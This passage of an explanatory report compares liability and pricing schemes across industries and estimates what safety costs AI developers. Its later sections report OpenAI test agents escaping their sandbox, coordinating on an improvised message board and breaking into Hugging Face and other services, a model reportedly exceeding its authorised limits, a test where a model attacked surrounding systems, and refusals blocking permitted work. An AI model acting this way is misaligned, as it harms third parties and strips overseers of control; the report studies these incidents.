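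In the worked example, the corresponding thresholds were $50 billion and $25 billion, and the weakest developer had only $20 billion. The researchers would have had to give injurers fewer than 20 points to reproduce that developer's position. Their experiment shows that injurers who can't quite pay for all the harm don't necessarily take less care, but it did not test the case of a company that could pay for only a fifth of it.

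### When a fine displaces a moral motive

Students took half of the precautions even when they were not liable, which Angelova and colleagues had not expected. Some students were probably trying to protect the victim. Without liability, those who described themselves as more selfish took fewer precautions, and liability seems to have worked mainly by making selfish students more careful. Each student also had to decide before learning whether they would be the injurer or the victim, which may have made it easier to sympathise with the victim.

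Putting a price on harm might weaken any restraint people already show out of concern for others. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when they were late a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late.

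Late collections at the six centres that introduced a fine rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to 16 while it was in force. The centres dropped the fine for the last four weeks, when the average was 19. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell slightly over the study, from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. When the fine ended, they kept treating it as a service, now free. The other is that the contract had no terms on lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child. Parents could infer from the fine that the worst consequence was a charge of 10 shekels, and they would still believe this after the fine ended. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

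In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini ran a similar trial at ten centres and recorded each family's behaviour. As in the earlier trial, lateness rose after the fine began, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had already often been late. These parents may have had the least guilt to lose, or may have benefited most from learning that lateness was cheap, so this result does not settle the question either.

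By contrast, late collections fell after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports a drop from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the cost of lateness. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

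Deschamps and Pénin credit all three features of the scheme. Because the town introduced them together, the results cannot show which of them mattered. The power to exclude a child fits the explanation based on information, since parents in Asnières had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen. But the comparison is only between one year and the next, so something else may also have reduced lateness.

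A liability experiment also counts against the idea that legal penalties generally weaken moral motives. In *Laws and Norms*, by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, participants chose between actions that benefited them but could cause losses to strangers. Some faced no liability, while others faced strict liability or a negligence rule. The researchers enforced the rules either fully or so weakly that participants still gained by breaking them. They found that liability made participants give more weight to losses that nobody would compensate, even when the rule was too weak to deter them. If a weak penalty acted like a low price, it should have made participants less concerned about strangers.

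### Whether the results apply to companies

The moral explanation for the day-care result applies to a company only if someone there already holds back out of concern for others and would no longer do so once harm had a price. Some executives may well feel such concern. But finance staff compare costs with revenues whether or not there is a fine, so a fine would probably reduce guilt less among people at a company than in a parent who sees the teacher every day.

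The explanation based on information applies more easily to companies, because even a purely selfish one could respond this way. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion thinks there is a 10% chance that the government would shut it down after a serious accident. Its expected penalty is then $2 billion per accident. If the legislature sets a fine of $500 million, and the developer concludes that nothing worse will happen, its expected penalty falls by three-quarters. A low cap on damages could have the same effect.

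Ordinary damages are less likely to backfire than the Haifa fine because they increase with the harm. The fine was the same for a delay of ten minutes or an hour, and it was less than a babysitter's hourly wage. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Damages for negligence are also more than a price because, as *Unpacking Negligence Liability* points out, the court tells the defendant that it has broken a standard of behaviour.

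The laboratory results are harder to apply to AI developers. In Jena, a precaution cost about 17 cents, and no student lost customers by taking it. Participants in the online race did fall behind when they chose Safe, but a participant's risky choices endangered nobody else. A frontier developer may be racing a rival while its choices could also harm strangers. Fernández Domingos and Han list liability among the mechanisms that future race experiments should test.

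## What liability and pricing did in other industries

Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers, shipping companies and owners of nuclear reactors have all faced bills for harm far larger than the stakes in any laboratory experiment. Researchers have compared accidents before and after the rules changed, and the results are mixed. Liability has had the smallest measurable effect on products whose buyers could judge the danger and whose makers were already regulated. The case for liability is stronger when the victims have no dealings with the company, but companies can then gain by finding ways to avoid paying.

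### Products that hurt their own buyers

A company that sells a dangerous product tends to lose customers, and a regulator may force it to fix the product anyway. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that lawsuits improve safety only if they add something to these pressures. They give the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower's blades from throwing stones. If neither buyers nor regulators understand what the shield does, the threat of a lawsuit may be the maker's only reason to fit it. (A court might overlook the shield too, for the same lack of information.)

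Some of the evidence on whether liability makes products safer comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when American product lawsuits multiplied. Makers of small private aircraft spent $24 million on claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly than it had before. A childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus stayed the same even as lawsuits over it rose from about two to 217 a year within a decade.

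The researcher John Graham studied the car industry and found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five vehicle safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank. He did not find that liability was necessary for the improvement in any of them, though it may have hastened some. Bad publicity and pressure from regulators mattered more, but lawsuits can create bad publicity.

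These tests are weak. A vaccine may have stayed the same because its makers had no safer version to switch to, and accident rates depend on many things besides lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell accept that there are few studies, but they also point out that the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive. If liability barely improves a product's safety, it may not be worth that expense.

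Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that Polinsky and Shavell would abolish a whole body of law because nobody has produced a particular kind of statistical evidence for it. Goldberg and Zipursky doubt any body of law could pass that test, and they think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much. Above all, they believe a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account. That is a claim about justice, so someone could accept it and still doubt that lawsuits make products safer. On safety, Goldberg and Zipursky are right that failing to find an effect in three industries does not prove there is none.

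Some harms from AI, such as the chatbot errors that cost Tsoy's travel agencies money, resemble these cases. But regulators do not require an American developer to obtain anything like the certificate that an aircraft maker needs for a new design. Liability is therefore more necessary for AI than it was for aircraft, even when the victims are customers.

### When aircraft owners could no longer sue

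In 1994, Congress protected the makers of small aircraft (those with fewer than 20 seats) from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. About two-thirds of the fleet was already that old, so most owners immediately lost the right to sue. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit to study how owners and pilots behave. A maker cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly it.

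The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The working paper by Helland and Tabarrok (2008) gives a lower estimate of 11%, based on a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They got almost the same figure when they looked only at models with planes that turned 18 after the law passed. The effect disappeared when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, so the drop was probably not just something that happens to planes at 18. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 showed a drop of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

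Pilots and owners took more care after they lost the right to sue. They were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. They already flew little at night, when flying is more dangerous, and they cut that by about two-thirds. They also retired some planes sooner. Part of the fall in accidents therefore came from flying less, which is a gain only if the flights were worth less than the risk.

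Helland and Tabarrok interpret this as moral hazard, because the prospect of damages had worked like insurance for owners. If that prospect made owners less careful even when their own lives were at risk, a business that connects an AI agent to its payment system might also be less careful when it expects the developer to cover any loss. Businesses can limit what an agent may do, much as pilots can choose not to fly at night, but they would have less reason to do so if the developer had to pay for everything.

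The study does not show that makers' liability is useless. Because it holds the makers' care constant, it cannot detect whether they designed new planes less carefully once they knew their liability would end after 18 years. It also has little bearing on a catastrophe that kills strangers, who cannot protect themselves with precautions like a pilot's filing of a flight plan.

Liability can also make people less safe by raising prices. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to makers' rising liability costs. Owners kept flying older planes, and the paper estimates that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

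Liability probably didn't cause the whole collapse in sales, since a recession and expensive fuel also hurt aircraft makers in the early 1980s. But the mechanism is plausible, and a version of it could apply to AI. If liability made a well-guarded model much more expensive, some customers would switch to a free model whose safeguards anyone can remove. They could switch immediately, whereas a fleet of aircraft takes years to age. The effect on overall harm would depend on how many people switched and what they used the free model for.

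### Oil spills and toxic releases

Polinsky and Shavell make an exception for harm to strangers. A pizza parlour that poisons its customers will lose business, but one whose delivery van hits a pedestrian probably won't. They point out that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after its tanker the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Revenue also depends on the price of oil, so some customers may have left, but too few to stop revenue from rising.

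Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. For a large tanker, the act raised the limit on the owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of the ship's size), and it removed the limit for gross negligence. States could still impose unlimited liability under their own laws. The act also required tankers to have double hulls, but gave owners of existing ships up to 25 years to comply, depending mostly on the ship's age and size.

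Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after 1990. The Oil Pollution Act of that year changed both liability and ship design, so the total drop does not show how much each contributed. Double hulls cannot explain much of the early improvement, because spills fell in the early 1990s, when most tankers still had single hulls. Liability may explain some of it, but the Act also introduced new rules for crews and emergency planning, and no shipping company wanted to cause another spill like the *Exxon Valdez*'s.

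A better test would count accidents separately from the oil lost in each. If liability made owners more careful, the number of groundings and collisions should have fallen. Double hulls do not prevent such accidents, but they should have reduced the amount of oil spilled in each.

A frontier developer could harm strangers without losing customers, as Exxon did. However, investigators can usually trace an oil slick to a particular ship, while harm from AI can be hard to trace. Regulators also knew that double hulls would reduce the damage from a grounding. AI developers have no equivalent safeguard that a legislature could require and an inspector could check by looking.

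Hazardous waste laws provide a cleaner test of liability, because American states made polluters strictly liable at different times. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases across states and years, and finds that strict liability made them less frequent and less severe. The effect appears only when the analysis allows for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule. States with many spills have more reason to pass a tough law, which would make the law look ineffective in a simple comparison.

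Of the cases here, this one gives the most direct evidence that companies take more care when they must pay for harm to strangers. But the effect depended on firm size, and small firms were partly sheltered from liability.

### Leaving the danger to a company with little to lose

Shavell's judgment-proof problem concerns firms that happen to have too few assets to pay for the harm they might do. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied whether firms deliberately avoid liability this way when a hazard causes disease many years after exposure. Suppose one step in making a product exposes workers to a chemical that causes cancer 20 years later. A large manufacturer that does this step itself puts all its assets at risk. If it outsources the step to a small supplier, that supplier may have closed or have almost no assets left by the time the workers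 fall ill.

In a book chapter of the same title, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in American liability rules to large changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. They suggest that firms' efforts to shed hazardous work may be a significant problem.

Counting new small firms is an indirect way to detect whether companies are dodging damages, because stricter liability might also make room for newcomers by raising established companies' costs and prices. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* offers partial evidence of dodging. It finds signs that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes where polluters were strictly liable, but not that their number necessarily grew. Liability might therefore change which firms do the dangerous work more than how many small firms there are.

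A developer would find it difficult to move the training of a frontier model to a small company, because training requires enormous computing power. It could move the riskiest uses more easily, for example by licensing its model to a start-up that lets AI agents trade or run laboratory equipment with little supervision. If the courts blamed the start-up for an accident, the victims would collect very little, and the developer would keep its licence fees.

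Harm from AI, such as theft from a bank account, typically appears sooner than the harm Ringleb and Wiggins studied, which could take 20 years. But a small company can run out of money just as easily when the harm is immediate. A legislature could discourage this kind of arrangement by keeping the developer liable for what its licensees do, or by requiring the licensees to carry insurance. The aviation evidence is a reason to prefer insurance when the licensee has more control over the risk than the developer.

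### Nuclear power's shared bill

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known attempt to make an industry with catastrophic risks insure itself. Owners of commercial nuclear plants must buy private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs the public more than this insurance covers, the owners of all US reactors must contribute (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Act caps the industry's total liability and channels claims to the operator, whose insurance pays even if a supplier built the part that failed.

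The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums as of July 2025, when the scheme covered 95 reactors.

| Source of money | Most that each payer owes | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million | $500 million |
| Charge on the owners of all reactors | About $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
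| Surcharge if claims may exceed those sums | About $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Further relief, if Congress approves it | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

The nuclear industry's total coverage is a little over $16 billion. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its private insurance in 2025. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Private insurers had $140 million available at the time, so the owners of other reactors did not have to contribute.

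Suppose an accident at a company's only reactor did $100 billion of harm to the public. Under the Act, the company would owe about $166 million, which is less than 0.2% of the harm and the same amount per reactor as every careful owner would owe. The company would also lose its plant, which is a strong reason to be careful, but it would have that reason without the Act. Friedman's proposal for AI avoids this weakness because the developer at fault would have to spend all its own assets before its rivals paid anything.

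The scheme does give owners a reason to worry about each other. If all 95 reactors are equally risky, 94 of every 95 dollars the company expects to pay will be for accidents at reactors it does not run.

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that nuclear insurance has led to unusually good private oversight, and that the same approach should be used for AI. The pool of insurers that sells the private cover sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and gives the owners its reports and recommendations. The owners also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

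It is less clear how much of this oversight comes from the Price-Anderson Act. Owners have to join the institute if they belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer which they jointly own. It provides the $1.06 billion of *property* cover that each site needs to stabilise and clean up its own plant after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires this cover under a separate rule that it adopted after Three Mile Island. Trout also credits peer pressure, the fragility of public trust and the constant threat of regulation. Owners may therefore have policed each other mainly to protect their plants and their industry's reputation, and only a little to avoid a charge of $166 million.

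Critics of the Act call its cap a subsidy. In a $100 billion accident, about $84 billion of harm would fall on the victims or, if Congress stepped in, on taxpayers. Owners do not pay for that risk, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of such an accident, which nobody knows well. If it were one in a million per reactor per year, the expected uncovered harm would be $84,000 per reactor per year, a small fraction of an average site's insurance premium. If it were one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $8.4 million, several times the premium.

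Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps every company's liability. He argues that setting a cap well above what a company could pay, and requiring it to insure up to that cap, is better than liability that is unlimited in name only. He adds that insurance without a cap would be too expensive to buy, and that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would probably make companies reduce their activity without making them more careful.

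This is a good argument about compensation, because victims can collect $16 billion even if the company at fault is nearly worthless. It is weaker as an argument that the American scheme encourages care, because a utility with $20 billion in assets could lose all of it under ordinary liability but only $166 million per reactor under the Act. Insurers' inspections have to make up for that smaller incentive, and no one can tell whether they have, because no one can observe how the industry would have behaved without the cap.

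Insurance and inspection can also fail. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that Japan's nuclear oversight had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while complying with formal procedures. The paper notes that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself, but suggests that a federal body could offer one, as a kind of safe harbour, to AI developers that adopt rigorous safety practices.

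Trout would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for AI incidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and would make insurance compulsory. He sees the same basic difficulty in insuring AI and nuclear power, since the worst accidents are too rare for insurers to price from past claims. Nuclear insurers dealt with this by modelling how an accident might unfold and by sending in engineers. One bad accident could also turn the public against every AI developer, as nuclear owners feared would happen to them after Three Mile Island. That risk would give developers a reason to watch one another.

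The differences between AI developers and nuclear owners are at least as important as the similarities. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear owners' $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion. Most American utilities served their own regions when they set up the institute, so a utility lost few customers by telling others how to run a reactor safely. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and in the racing models they gain by hiding their progress. An inspector from a rival company would see commercial secrets as well as safety problems.

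A reactor also stays in one place, whereas an insurer can't inspect every copy of an AI model or insist that someone switch it off once the developer has published its weights. Making developers exclusively liable would also give businesses that deploy AI less reason to be careful. Trout replies that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That is probably true of a model that escapes control, but less true of one that a business has given too much access to its accounts.

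### A price on sulphur dioxide

The nuclear scheme charges owners only after an accident, whereas the United States charged power stations for sulphur dioxide as they emitted it. This gas causes acid rain and lung disease. Under a 1990 law, the government issued a limited number of permits each year from 1995, starting with the dirtiest plants. Each permit allowed one ton of emissions, and plants could trade permits.

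Suppose a permit cost $150. A plant that could remove a ton of sulphur dioxide for $100 would do so and sell its spare permit. A plant that would have to spend $400 would buy the permit instead. Together they would cut emissions by one ton for $100, and the government would not need to know either plant's costs.

American power stations emitted nearly 16 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and about 10 million in 2005. Estimates of the yearly cost of these reductions settled at about $1 billion to $2 billion, far below the government's original forecasts. Emissions trading was only part of the reason, because cheaper rail freight had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable for many plants in the Midwest, and some would have switched to it without trading.

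The price could work because the government could measure emissions. Plants had to fit monitors that recorded them continuously, and a plant without enough permits owed a fine of $2,000 for each ton its permits didn't cover. The government could charge for emissions without waiting for anyone to fall ill or proving whose smoke was responsible.

Frontier AI has even fewer large producers than the electricity industry, so keeping track of them would be easy. Some can probably also reduce risk more cheaply than others, and trading saves the most money when those costs differ. But regulators could tell whether a power station had cut its pollution by reading an accurate monitor, and they have no such instrument for the risk that a model adds.

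## What safety has cost and earned AI companies

Developers can measure some of what they spend on making their models safer. Safeguards use computing power and sometimes refuse useful requests. Engineers have to build and test them, and the developer loses sales if this work delays a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published percentages for computing, and Anthropic has also published them for refusals. OpenAI has described the costs of staff time and delay but given no figures, although delay is probably the most expensive of the four.

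### Computing for safeguards

Anthropic checks conversations with Claude, its AI model, using classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to spot attempts to get dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the share Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

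*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper design, in which a simple detector checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more capable classifier. Anthropic tried this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025.

OpenAI also monitors its models while it trains and tests them. Its systems check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of break-ins, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the cost.

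| Safeguard | Extra computing | Measured against | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | The cost of running the model | Up 0.38 percentage points |
| Anthropic's later classifiers | 3.5% | Anthropic's previous classifier system | 0.05% of queries |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% | The computing that it monitors | No figure given |

The 3.5% and 23.7% figures have different baselines, so comparing them does not show how far the cost fell. If the later classifiers cost 3.5% as much as the earlier ones, they would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model.

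Even the 2025 figure is small relative to revenue. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion in revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If the 2025 classifiers had run on all of that traffic, they would have accounted for about $460 million of the spending, or just under 3% of revenue. The later classifiers, at less than 1% of serving costs, would have accounted for about $20 million.

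OpenAI's 20% is harder to convert because the company has not said how much of its computing is subject to monitoring. It requires monitoring whenever its strongest models use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards models for completing tasks. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not directly pass the cost on to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

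### Useful requests refused

Even when the average refusal rate is low, refusals can seriously hamper a few customers. Claude may refuse a security researcher's requests every day but never refuse someone who uses it to write emails.

OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, though it gives no figure for how often this happens.

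OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers AI for cyber defence a critical source of revenue, so the restriction held back a product it was trying to sell.

Enforcing rules on use may cost more than running classifiers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months. Only part of this is a cost of safety, because these customers probably include rival developers using Claude's answers to train their own models, whom Anthropic would have commercial reasons to cut off anyway.

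### The accident at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. These models had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, and they were supposed to stay off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in the test got online through flaws in OpenAI's systems, traded discoveries on an improvised message board and searched for answers to their tasks.

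The agents broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown software flaws and login details they had found online. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of the direct harm was an externality. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and OpenAI reports that the accident did not affect its own customers' data or how its products worked. OpenAI does not estimate Hugging Face's losses in its account. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

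OpenAI might have prevented the break-in fairly cheaply by monitoring these tests, as it already did for many of its training runs. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI improved it after studying what these agents had done. One of its teams had also noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp how serious this was.

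Suppose monitoring the tests would have cost $5 million and the accident cost OpenAI $500 million in lost work (both figures are invented). Monitoring would have been profitable if it cut the chance of such an accident by more than one percentage point, even without counting Hugging Face's losses. Preventing accidents can therefore be one of the main financial returns on safety. But a company that estimates the chance at 0.1% will skip the monitoring, and before July 2026 developers had little experience on which to base an estimate.

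### Staff, testing and delay

OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July. It stopped research that let its strongest models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted it piece by piece. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

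| What OpenAI held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | The break-in and Astra's abilities | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of such training | The break-in and Astra's abilities | Until 28 August |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | Astra's abilities | Several weeks |
| Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | Until 1 October |
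| GPT-6.1 Astra | It needed more time to meet safety standards | Still held back on 18 November |

The last item may turn out to be the most expensive. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI confirms that it was holding the model back and acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases.

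OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not say how many people it moved or how much money it lost.

Anthropic had accidents too. At the end of August, it announced in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review what had happened. Anthropic later told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

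### What a month's delay might cost

Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of what delay can cost. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) rose from about $9 billion to over $65 billion in the seven months to July 2026, according to press reports. That is about 33% a month. If every release had come a month later and revenue had followed the same path one month behind, revenue in the last month would have been about $4.1 billion instead of $5.4 billion. Lost revenue over all seven months would have been about $4.7 billion.

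This estimate assumes that all of Anthropic's growth depends on new releases, which is almost certainly wrong. Anthropic reported in its share-offering documents that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. If it could not have served more customers, a later release would have cost it less than estimated. But the estimate also leaves out customers lost to rivals, some of whom might never come back.

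The estimate also depends heavily on when the delay happens. Anthropic recorded revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The nine-month total implies about $16.7 billion in the third quarter, or growth of only about 13% a month. At that rate, a one-month delay would have reduced average monthly revenue by about $640 million, half the first estimate.

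Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving customers, sales partners and marketing, so the $1.3 billion in lost revenue would mean about $860 million in lost profit. That is still nearly twice what the 2025 classifiers would have cost over six months.

For a company growing at 13% a month, a month's delay can cost more than a tenth of a month's revenue, far more than delay costs in Gan's racing model. The cost would be lower if every developer waited, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the summer of 2026, which probably lowered the cost for each.

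### Bills that continue during a pause

Developers reserve computing power years in advance, and much of the bill is due whether they use it or not. In an early, confidential version of its share-offering documents, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). An updated public filing listed $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. The two totals cover different sets of agreements, so the difference between them does not measure new spending.

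According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic signed contracts to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

A pause does not add to that bill, but under a fixed contract it does not reduce it either, so Anthropic bears the whole loss of sales. If Anthropic could hand the computers back for a month, it would save $3.1 billion, more than twice the $1.3 billion of revenue in the delay estimate. Long-term contracts therefore make a pause more expensive than it would be for a company that rented computing by the day.

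Anthropic could recover part of the cost of pausing training, because it uses the same pool of computing for research and for customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic paused training while customers were waiting for capacity, it could sell them some of the freed computing. It would then give up future models but earn more revenue at first. This would not help if the danger came from a model already in use.

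Anthropic can probably afford a short pause in training. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, enough to pay SpaceXAI for about three and a half years if it had no other bills. But its five largest computing deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for them. A two-week pause would hardly affect that growth, but a year-long one might threaten the company's survival.

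### Whether customers pay for safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that safety helps the company sell its models, because businesses want AI they can easily control and understand. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises this argument, which Amodei has an obvious interest in making.

Anthropic's sales are consistent with his claim but are weak evidence for it. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work. They may have chosen Claude because they trusted it, because it wrote better code, or both. Better evidence would come from a buyer that scored rival models separately on safety and ability, or from a survey of buyers who had turned a model down.

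Some safety work improves the product. OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A business that gives an agent access to its files would prefer Astra's behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly exceeded its authority at times, which could also have hurt customers. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to hold it back, much as the travel agencies in Tsoy's model had reasons to fix their chatbots.

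Customers have less reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers. Monitoring the July tests would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have made ChatGPT better at drafting contracts. Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, who links this partly to unpopular Claude models and to how impressive Astra was. That same quarter, OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Any punishment from customers was too small to outweigh whatever else was helping its sales. The comparison is weak because Anthropic had also disclosed accidents, but OpenAI's experience resembles Exxon's after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

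Other benefits are hard to find in company accounts. A researcher who worries about AI might accept lower pay to work for a careful developer, but payroll records don't show why anyone took a job. Officials might be more willing to leave a company alone if they trust it. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have earned OpenAI some goodwill of unknown value.

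### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department is a large buyer whose reaction to a developer's restraint is well documented. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides later failed to agree on what the department could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

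In March 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop contractors from using Claude. Anthropic challenged both decisions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out about AI policy. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

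*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the majority in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but ruled that its motives did not matter. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that the company might stop Claude from doing work the contract allowed. A customer can therefore see a restriction that protects other people as a defect when it blocks something the customer wants to do.

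Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

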